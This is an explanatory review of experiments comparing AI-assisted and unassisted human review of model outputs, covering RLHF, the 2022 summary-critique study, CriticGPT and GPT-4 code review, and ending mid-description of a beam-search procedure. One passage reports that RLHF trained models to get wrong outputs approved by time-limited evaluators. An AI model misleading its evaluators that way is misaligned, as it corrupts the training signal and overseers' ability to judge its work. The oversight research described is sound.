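# AI-assisted and unassisted human review of AI outputs: what the comparisons show

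## What assisted review is and what it is compared with

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what those models write. A reviewer reads a model's answer, then scores it, chooses between it and another answer, or writes a list of its problems. In assisted review, the reviewer also sees the output of an AI assistant while judging. The assistant is often a critic, a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer, usually as comments attached to quoted passages. The reviewer still makes the final judgement. Together, the reviewer and the assistant form a human-AI team, which is compared with an unassisted reviewer who does the same work without AI help.

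*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the reasoning behind assisted review. Training a model on human feedback works only as well as people can evaluate its outputs, and some outputs, such as a long program or a summary of a text the reviewer has not read in full, take a great deal of effort to evaluate. Checking a claimed flaw is easier than searching for one. So if a model can learn to point out flaws, people may be able to check its suggestions and use them to judge answers they could not otherwise judge.

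### Why people judge model outputs

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for such judgements: training, evaluating and monitoring a model. In evaluation, people score a sample of outputs so that developers know how good the model is. In monitoring, they look for bad behaviour in a system already running. In training, a judgement affects far more than the one answer it concerns.

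The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

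In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had a team of 40 contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. They trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer, then used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors also rated the finished model's outputs, so human judgement was both the training signal and the main test of whether training had worked.

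A common form of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a number r and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers either one is 50%. If one answer leads by a point, the probability that a reviewer prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the reviewers' choices. Reviewers may record how strongly they prefer an answer, such as on a five-point or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers often reduce this to "A beat B" before training the reward model. If a reviewer overlooks a bug in A and prefers it to a correct answer B, training raises r(A) relative to r(B), and the reinforcement-learning step then makes answers like A more common. One such mistake has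 little effect among thousands of comparisons, but it matters when most reviewers make the same mistake.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this effect. People typically had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's outputs were correct. RLHF did not make the models better at the tasks, but it increased the rate at which people approved wrong outputs by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

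AI systems now do much of the rating that people once did. But Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to supply the correct answers used in benchmarks.

### How much people miss without a separate critic

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code with little supervision. The study used a within-subject design, in which every participant worked under every condition, so the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions. Each person did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect, meaning that the program passed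 the checks but broke a task requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

In one task, the program had to calculate what each member of a club owed. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

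Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the mandatory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its code. A task-specific check produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant had the evidence on screen but did not see what it meant.

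The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the catch rate was 8% on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. It also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants also had some AI help, since they could ask the agent to check its own work, but they had no independent critic. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate of professional reviewers at an AI company. It is better evidence that people can check a program, feel sure of it and still miss a defect that the right test would have exposed.

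### The three arms of a full comparison

An experiment to test whether an assistant helps needs up to three conditions, or arms, using the same items: the human alone, the AI alone and the human-AI team. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a design where an AI model and human raters judge each item separately, and other human raters judge it with one of two kinds of assistance.

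A human-AI team shows a team gain if it does better than the human alone, and complementarity if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

A reviewer working with an AI can do better than the reviewer alone but worse than the AI alone. For example, if 100 programs each deserve either approval or rejection, the reviewer alone might judge 62 correctly, the AI alone 80, and the reviewer working with the AI 74. The AI's help raises the reviewer's score by 12, but simply adopting the AI's verdicts would have got six more right.

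A team scores lower than the AI alone when the reviewer overturns more right verdicts than wrong ones. Suppose the AI judges 80 of 100 items correctly, and the reviewer corrects 6 of its 20 errors but overturns 12 of its 80 correct verdicts. The team then scores 80 + 6 − 12 = 74, whereas a reviewer who accepted every verdict would score 80. Over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's judgement when it is wrong, therefore limits how much a team can improve on a strong AI, and so does overturning the AI's judgement when it is right.

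Complementarity is only possible if people and AI make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) checked this on 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering tasks such as spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan is safe. Groups of three unassisted raters, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the human groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0%. That is the most that choosing between them could achieve, and it would be hard to reach because it requires knowing when the AI is wrong.

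Team gain is common across many kinds of experiments, but complementarity is not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They call team gain "augmentation" and complementarity "synergy", and measure both with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Teams scored 0.53 higher than humans alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and 0.35 lower than the better of the human and the AI (0.18 to 0.52).

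Only 171 of those 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The tasks also go far beyond reviewing model outputs, results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction while the researchers checked small samples by hand. However, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, an earlier review by the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar shortfall of 0.23 in a largely separate set of studies, most of them on older kinds of AI. In that review, combining the two improved performance when the human alone was better than the AI alone, and reduced it when the AI was better.

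The unassisted human baseline can be one person's judgment or the combined judgment of several people. When Jain and colleagues had people judge the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An assisted reviewer who scored 79% would do better than the average individual but worse than the majority vote. The AI in that study scored 87.7%, also by a vote, taken over many samples from one model. A fair comparison has to state how many people and how many AI samples went into each score.

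### Critiques, false alarms and verdicts

"Better review" can mean several things. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who trained OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT, imagine two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes no false claims but raises only two minor quibbles. Which is better depends on what the critique is for, so they had raters score several qualities separately, on scales from 1 to 7. Raters judged whether the critique left out any clear and severe problem (comprehensiveness), whether it caught a particular bug known in advance, and whether it contained invented bugs (reported problems that do not exist) or nitpicks (real problems too small to matter). They also scored its overall helpfulness.

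The trade-off is between recall, the share of real problems that a critique reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. Suppose a ten-line program has four real bugs, on lines 2, 5, 7 and 9.

- A cautious reviewer reports lines 2 and 5. Both reports are right, so precision is 2/2, or 100%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%.
- A critic reports lines 2, 5 and 7 and also three lines that are fine. Precision falls to 3/6, or 50%, and recall rises to 3/4, or 75%.
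- Somebody who flags all ten lines gets perfect recall, 4/4, with a precision of 4/10, or 40%.

The last case shows why a count of bugs found means little without a count of false alarms. Comprehensiveness resembles recall, but it is based on a rater's opinion about severe omissions rather than a count of bugs.

A study can also measure the overall verdict, the reviewer's single judgement of the whole output. Saunders and colleagues collected both kinds of result, asking people to list flaws in a summary and also to rate its quality from 1 to 7. Finding more flaws does not always change the verdict. If the verdict on the ten-line program is simply "accept" or "reject", the cautious reviewer and the critic both reject it, even though the critic found a third bug. On a correct program, a single false alarm may be enough to make the verdict wrong, and an experiment that uses only flawed programs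 cannot detect this. The distinction matters for RLHF because the ordinary reward model learns from scores and preferences, so a longer list of bugs affects training only if it changes a score or a preference.

### Where reference answers come from

All of these measures need a reference answer, meaning a verdict or list of flaws that the experimenter treats as correct. Saunders and colleagues point out that without one, a rise in reported flaws could mean that assisted reviewers found more real problems or that they accepted more bad suggestions.

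One solution is to insert flaws deliberately. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one, and Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries and record the intended flaw. The experimenter then knows at least one flaw that a good reviewer should find. The main weakness is that inserted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models make by themselves. The code or summary may also contain other flaws, so experimenters still need to check a report that matches no inserted flaw before counting it as a false alarm.

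Using flaws that a person found earlier avoids this artificiality. McAleese and colleagues also used programs that a reviewer had scored low and identified as having a clear problem. But somebody has already caught every flaw in such a set, so it leaves out the ones people tend to miss, where an assistant would be most useful.

Expert labels, the third source, are only as accurate as the experts who assign them. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels they judged at least 90% accurate. That threshold is sensible, but it still allows one label in ten to be wrong. On questions with two possible answers, a perfect reviewer would then score 90%, and a gap of a few points between two arms may come from errors in the labels.

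Where no expert is available, experimenters can treat the answer that several reviewers agree on as correct, but the reviewers may all miss the same error. The three-person votes in Shi and colleagues' study were wrong on more than a third of items, and the majority votes in Jain and colleagues' study on about a fifth. McAleese and colleagues looked at answers in ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor working without a critique marked such answers down substantially in only 6% of cases. When CriticGPT had reported a problem and the contractor could read its critique, the figure was 24%. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the second group, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the effect of a critique, but it does suggest that two people can agree on "flawless" because both missed the same problem.

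## Finding flaws with and without an AI critic

Two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries in June 2022 and one on code in June 2024, are the usual evidence that an AI critic helps people find flaws. In both, reviewers reported more problems when they had a critic. In a third experiment, also from 2024, professional developers who started from an AI's review found no more of the flaws the researchers had inserted than developers who started without one. All three experiments gave reviewers a ready-made list of problems, and the quality of that list seems to explain much of the difference in results.

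### Reviewing summaries (2022)

Saunders and colleagues used topic-based summarisation, in which the writer summarises only one aspect of a text. One question in their data is about the setting of a short story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The answer describes a medieval kingdom but omits that the kingdom is in a video game, which the narrator reveals only in the closing words. A reviewer who stopped reading the story early would probably approve the answer.

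The critic was a GPT-3-style language model, from the family that preceded ChatGPT. Contractors wrote more than 15,000 critiques of topic-based summaries, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. They trained the same model to write summaries, so the critic was no more capable than the summarizer it reviewed. They also trained it to predict whether a person would call a critique valid and helpful, and used the predicted probability as a "helpfulness score".

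The experiment used texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote an honest one, and the same person wrote a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Two people reviewed each summary, one alone and one with the critic's help, so each question needed six reviewers, none of whom had seen the text before. They had no time limit and were told to list as many different problems as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed.

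Assisted reviewers saw eight comments from the critic, each pointing out one problem. The researchers generated the comments at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, which appeared next to each comment. Reviewers could click a button to copy a comment into their own list and then edit it.

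Assisted reviewers listed about 50% more problems than unassisted reviewers, with increases for all three kinds of summary. Minor problems made up the largest part of the increase, but reviewers also reported more major and critical ones. Complaints about missing information rose more than complaints about errors. On the model's own summaries, unassisted reviewers found something to criticise 54% of the time and assisted reviewers 78% of the time.

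To check that reviewers hadn't simply accepted bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues consulted the people who had written the misleading summaries. Unassisted reviewers had found the intended flaw 27% of the time and assisted reviewers 45% of the time, with a standard error of about five points on each figure. The writers also judged whether the other reported problems were valid, and accepted 73% of those from unassisted reviewers and 71% of those from assisted reviewers. With assistance, the number of valid problems per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the reports did not become noticeably less accurate.

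This is good evidence that assistance helps reviewers find more flaws, although assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the intended ones. The writers who judged validity were contractors too, and they could have been wrong about problems they hadn't thought of. But they had an advantage over most judges in this field because they had created the intended flaw and knew where it was.

The critic's comments also replaced some of the reviewers' own searching. Assisted reviewers copied about as many problems from the critic as unassisted reviewers found in total. If the total rose by half with assistance, assisted reviewers wrote only about half as many problems of their own as unassisted reviewers did. They edited only 15.3% of the critic's comments they used.

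Assistance cost almost no extra time. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues compared no comments, four comments and eight comments:

| Comments shown | Average time (minutes) | Average number of problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

In the main experiment, assisted reviewers took slightly longer than unassisted ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of problems each person wrote down. Each extra problem was associated with about one extra minute.

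The researchers didn't score the critic's eight comments as a review on their own, so the experiment shows a team gain but can't show complementarity. In a separate test, people rated the critic's comments as helpful substantially less often than human-written comments. A critic can therefore write worse comments than a person on average and still help that person, because a reviewer can choose the useful ones from a list of eight. The researchers also note that their task was fairly easy. It took reviewers at most about ten minutes, so a critic had less to add than it would on a hard task.

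### Detecting a flaw and naming it

A critic can only help a reviewer with the flaws it names. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that the models did not mention in their critiques. They used the same model as a discriminator, which gave the probability that an answer contained some flaw without naming one, and as a critic, which wrote a comment naming a flaw.

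To compare the two on one scale, the researchers had the model write two summaries for the same question and chose between them in two ways. First, they picked the summary that the discriminator rated less likely to be flawed. Second, they had the model write a comment on each summary, had people judge whether each comment was valid and how severe the problem was, and picked the summary with the less severe problem. They then measured how often people preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same model.

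On this measure, choosing at random scores 50%. A perfect choice scores 75%, not 100%, because the ordinary summary is one of the original two. Half the time it is the one already chosen, which counts as half a win, and the other half of the time the chosen summary is better:

(½ × ½) + (½ × 1) = ¾

On topic-based summaries, the discriminator led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew larger. So the models could sometimes pick out the worse summary without writing a critique that gave a person a good reason to reject it. On two artificial tasks, addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques did better. That may be because a program with access to the right answers checked whether each critique was true, while nothing checked the discriminator.

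The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the model was detecting specific flaws and leaving them out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might mark a summary down because it recognises the style of a contractor whose summaries often have problems. The critic would then have no particular flaw to name.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a similar check on code, training discriminators to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can reveal bugs that a discriminator misses, so a discriminator's score is a poor guide to the most a critic could find.

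### CriticGPT and the review of code (2024)

CriticGPT came from the same model family as GPT-4 and started from the same checkpoint, or saved state, as the version of ChatGPT that its developers compared it with. In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution tests whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this is insecure because a folder with a similar name can pass the test. A folder called /safedir2 would pass, for example. CriticGPT also exaggerated other issues in the program.

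The critic in the 2022 experiment had learned by imitating people's critiques. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques, in three steps:

1. A contractor inserted bugs into a program that ChatGPT had written, and described each one as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The same contractor rated four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
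3. The researchers used the overall ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF, with critiques in place of a chatbot's answers.

The version of CriticGPT in the main results also used a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them by length and the reward model's score.

The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for when they rated a critique. Without a known bug, a contractor may prefer a critique for its style, fail to verify an obscure claim, or not notice that all the critiques missed the main problem. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

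Training on ratings made a large difference. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much initial training compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs, even without its search procedure. They call the extrapolation naive, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The unassisted reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes to write each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, and they declined 4% of them. They worked under much better conditions than people in studies that allow a few minutes per answer.

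In the team arm, contractors did the same job, but the form already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Each contractor then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each critique on the 1-to-7 scales for comprehensiveness, invented bugs and the other qualities. They also saw the description of the known bug. Nobody rated their own critique, because contractors had tended to rate their own work more generously than independent raters did.

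The researchers turned these ratings into preferences. If one critique scored 5 for overall quality and another scored 4, the first won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They summarised the wins and losses as Elo scores, the system that chess organisations use to rank players:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Elo scoring uses the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale. A lead of 100 points gives a critique a 64% chance of being preferred, and a lead of about 240 points gives it an 80% chance. The size of each win doesn't affect the score, so a 7 against a 1 counts the same as a 5 against a 4. A critic with a high Elo score often writes the better critique, but it could be only slightly better each time.

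### What the team found

On the programs with inserted bugs, McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT caught many more bugs than the unassisted contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. CriticGPT's critiques were also more comprehensive than ChatGPT's. After looking through the human critiques, the researchers concluded that the contractors missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, next because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and last because some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers think some people could certainly beat the models, but they consider these contractors representative of the people who were reviewing ChatGPT's code.

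The researchers report results for contractors working with CriticGPT on the programs with detected bugs, which a contractor had caught during ordinary work on ChatGPT. These assisted contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. There was therefore a team gain in comprehensiveness but no complementarity. The contractors contributed by removing some of CriticGPT's false alarms and nitpicks.

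Raters preferred the human-CriticGPT team's critique to the unassisted human's 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's to the unassisted human's 62.8% of the time. The difference between those figures is too small to show that either the team or CriticGPT alone was better.

### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

Reports about CriticGPT often quote "60%", "63%" or "80%" without making clear what the researchers compared. The 63% figure is especially confusing because two different results round to it.

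| Comparison | Test set | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Team over unassisted human | Detected bugs | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone over unassisted human | Detected bugs | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone over ChatGPT alone | Detected bugs | 62.7% |
| Critic alone over unassisted human | Inserted bugs | Over 80% |

The 63% figure is correct for two different comparisons. In the abstract of their paper, McAleese and colleagues report that the critic's critiques were preferred over human reviewers' critiques in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

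News reports cited different comparisons for the 63% preference for CriticGPT. McKay, in *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, reported a 63% preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported a 63% preference for CriticGPT over humans and attributed it partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks. That explanation fits only the comparison with ChatGPT, because CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks than ChatGPT did but many more than humans did.

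OpenAI wrote that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". heise online's *CriticGPT* misreported this as people with CriticGPT performing 60 percent better. If the critic had made no difference, raters would still have preferred the assisted critique 50% of the time, so the result is a lead of about ten points over chance. It doesn't translate directly into a percentage increase in bugs found.

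The lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8% for the team's result, which extends about one standard error on each side. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 56% to 65%, and would still exclude 50%.

### How each test set tilts the result

Contractors had access to an AI critic while they inserted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This should make the bugs harder for AI critics to find, but the filter was mild. If a critic finds a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time would pass the check 27% of the time, and one that it finds half the time would pass 88% of the time. So the check mainly removed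 bugs that the critic found almost every time. The researchers didn't always enforce it, and the contractors used ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT as the critic, not the final CriticGPT.

However, most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same contractors inserting bugs in the same way. The version without the search procedure had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs, and on detected bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The figure of over 80% therefore applies to the kind of bug CriticGPT was mostly trained on, and some of its lead over people might disappear on the mistakes that models make by themselves.

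The detected bugs favour the unassisted human because a human had already found every one of them. For example, suppose 100 programs each contain one bug. Sixty bugs are easy, and a reviewer finds each with 80% probability. The other forty are hard, and a reviewer finds each with 10% probability. The first reviewer finds 48 easy bugs and 4 hard ones, and those 52 become the test set. A second reviewer of equal skill would find about 75% of the bugs in the test set, but only 52% of the bugs in the original 100 programs.

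Raters judged human critiques comprehensive more often on detected bugs than on inserted ones, and they judged the detected bugs less severe. The gain on bugs that reviewers usually overlook could be larger than the 60.4% result suggests, but this experiment can't show how much larger.

### When a supplied review narrows the search

Experiments on code review outside AI training raise a different possibility, that a list of problems can stop people from looking elsewhere. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers wrote 72 reviews of six projects, each available in Java and Python and between 75 and 528 lines long.

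The researchers had inserted 48 issues into the programs. Some were bugs, such as converting a number to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of base 16. Most were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that doesn't match what the program does. Developers reviewed the programs in three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

- In the manual condition, they started from nothing.
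- In the automated condition, they started from a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had simply prompted to provide a detailed code review.
- In the third condition, they started from a review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers wrote it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, then told the developers that it was automatic.

The third condition imitates a perfect critic. It lets the researchers see what people do when nothing is wrong with the assistant's list.

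Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in the manual condition. But developers in both conditions found a median of 50% of the inserted issues. The additional issues were mostly unimportant. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the inserted issues, 1.8 for additional issues that people had found manually, and 1.6 for additional issues that GPT-4 had suggested.

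GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted issues on average, so the developers who used them added few inserted issues of their own. If people and GPT-4 had found issues independently, and the team had kept everything that either one found, the team would have found about 71% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

The real ceiling was probably lower, because issues that are easy for GPT-4 are likely to be easy for people too. Still, the team's 50% is far below it.

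The developers' other comments point to the same explanation. In the automated condition, they kept an average of 7.1 of GPT-4's issues and found 4.7 themselves, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. With the perfect list, they kept all the supplied issues (4.0 on average) and added 5.6. Reviewers' own contributions fell similarly in the 2022 experiment on summaries.

Tufano and colleagues also recorded which lines of code the reviewers commented on. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with assistance as without it, but assisted developers tended to comment on the same lines as each other. The 24 manual reviews together covered 484 different lines, and the 24 that started from a GPT-4 review covered 371. In one Java program, three manual reviews contained eight issues in places that only one reviewer had mentioned, compared with three such issues in three assisted reviews.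 This overlap matters most to an organisation that has several people check the same code, because a second reviewer is useful partly for looking where the first did not.

Assistance didn't save time. Manual reviews took a median of 37 minutes, compared with 42 for reviews that started from GPT-4's and 50 for those that started from the perfect list, though these differences were not statistically significant. Even when every comment was right, developers still had to read each one and check it against the code. Their confidence in their reviews also barely differed between conditions.

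This experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm from starting with GPT-4's review, and the researchers say that it may have been too small. After allowing for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, they estimated almost exactly no change in the odds of reporting an inserted issue. But the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double. For an issue that a developer working alone finds 50% of the time, the assisted rate could be anywhere from 33% to 66%. An effect as large as the one on misleading summaries, where the rate rose from 27% to 45%, would multiply the odds by 2.2, which is just outside this interval.

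Later writers have stated the result more strongly. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), which compares GPT-4 Turbo with human reviewers, cites the experiment as evidence that starting from an AI's review is "counterproductive" because people overlook issues elsewhere. The experiment provides good evidence that assisted reviewers concentrated on the same places, but weak evidence that they did a worse job overall, because they found the same share of inserted issues as unassisted reviewers and reported more issues in their final reviews.

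Some evidence also suggests that existing comments can help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked. So a comment can make people more alert to a type of problem as well as draw their attention to a particular line.

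### Why the experiments disagree

In the experiments with CriticGPT and with GPT-4's code reviews, people started from a review that an AI had already filled in, but the AIs differed in quality. CriticGPT was trained specifically to find bugs and outperformed the unassisted contractors. GPT-4 had only a one-sentence prompt and found 42% of the inserted issues, compared with a median of 50% for developers working alone. McAleese and colleagues studied bugs in short programs, while Tufano and colleagues used longer programs and inserted issues that mostly concerned how easy the code was to maintain.

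The two studies also measured success differently. Tufano and colleagues counted how many known issues appeared in each review. The 60.4% preference for the CriticGPT team came from raters' overall impression of a critique, including its style and general usefulness. If the code-review experiment had asked people which review they preferred, the longer assisted reviews might have won without containing more of the inserted issues.

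Despite these differences, the results are consistent with the idea that the list people start with largely determines what they find. Developers reported a median of 50% of the inserted issues when given GPT-4's list, and usually 100% when given the perfect list. Teams that started from CriticGPT's list were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT. In the experiment on summaries, reviewers copied most of the problems they reported from the list. In all these cases, people added problems of their own, but fewer than they would have found alone.

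On this account, a critic will help reviewers find more flaws if it finds more than they do alone, but it may add very little if it finds about as many, even if they are different ones. The best support is the comparison between GPT-4's list and the perfect list, because only the list differed. The other comparisons are weaker evidence because they involve different people, tasks and measures.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and AI reviewers have improved since then. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 human-written academic papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews without knowing which were which. The study had no human-AI team, so it doesn't show whether an expert who started from the AI's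 review would have improved it.

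## False alarms and what the human removes

The contractors who worked with CriticGPT improved its critiques mainly by deleting false alarms and nitpicks. Both take time to check, and a false alarm can also mislead the reviewer. OpenAI acknowledges that its contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after a model showed them problems that did not exist.

### Why a critic that catches more also invents more

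McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Such critiques are also more likely to include a nitpick. Across models, those that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

Suppose a critic finds four possible bugs in a program, with a 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% chance of being real. If it reports only the two most likely, it will report 1.6 real bugs and 0.4 false alarms on average. If it reports all four, it will average 2.2 real bugs and 1.8 false alarms, so the two extra reports add 0.6 real bugs and 1.4 false alarms. Reporting less likely bugs catches more real ones, but each extra real bug brings more false alarms than the one before. To catch more bugs without more false alarms, a critic has to get better at telling real bugs from false ones.

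The rating form made long critiques look worse still. It asked contractors whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and at least one "fake problem", but not how many. If every comment independently has an 85% chance of being right, the chance that a critique of n comments contains at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.85ⁿ

That gives 28% for two comments, 48% for four and 73% for eight. So a long critique can get a worse rating than a short one even when its individual comments are just as reliable.

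### Who raises the most false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that, for bugs contractors had detected in ordinary work, critiques by unassisted contractors had the fewest false alarms and nitpicks, followed by those from Human-CriticGPT teams, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. The gap between people and models was large, and CriticGPT's rate was substantially lower than ChatGPT's. The paper plots the rates as bars without percentages, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences. The researchers describe CriticGPT's absolute rate as "still quite high".

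The contractors' low false-alarm rate doesn't necessarily mean their individual comments were more reliable than CriticGPT's. They made fewer comments, which was the main reason they missed bugs but also gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The published comparison rates whole critiques, so it doesn't separate the reliability of comments from their number.

### What contractors did with the comments

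McAleese and colleagues counted how many comments the assisted contractors kept, deleted, reworded or added. The contractors most often kept or deleted comments, and on average they took each of the four actions at most about twice per critique.

These counts show that contractors didn't simply accept the list, but not that they deleted the right comments. Suppose CriticGPT makes 100 comments across many programs, of which 70 identify real problems and 30 are false alarms or nitpicks. A contractor who deletes half at random leaves about 35 good comments and 15 bad ones, so precision is still about 70%. But the critiques are shorter, so fewer of them contain a false alarm, and the contractor appears to have improved them.

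A selective contractor might delete 15 of the 30 bad comments and only 7 of the 70 real ones. That leaves 63 real comments out of 78, which raises precision to 81%, but the contractor has also discarded a tenth of the real problems.

The ratings fit selective deletion better than random deletion. Random deletion would have made the team's critiques less comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but the two were about equally comprehensive. However, the comprehensiveness question covered only clear and severe problems, so contractors could have deleted comments about real but minor problems without affecting the score. Comments they added may also have made up for mistaken deletions. The evidence suggests that contractors could tell bad comments from good ones better than chance, but it doesn't show how accurate they were on individual comments.

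### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues also had an automatic way to control the number of comments CriticGPT made. A critic trained only on contractors' ratings made few false claims but missed more problems. They used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques without too many false alarms.

Each of CriticGPT's comments follows a "highlight", which is a quotation from the answer under review. The search uses this format:

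1. The procedure forces the critic to begin a highlight, so it has to quote a passage and comment on it instead of ending the critique.
2. The critic generates four continuations. CriticGPT's reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure forces another highlight onto each of the two survivors. The critic generates four continuations of each, and the procedure keeps the best two of the eight.
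4. After two more rounds like this, four in all, the search has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.
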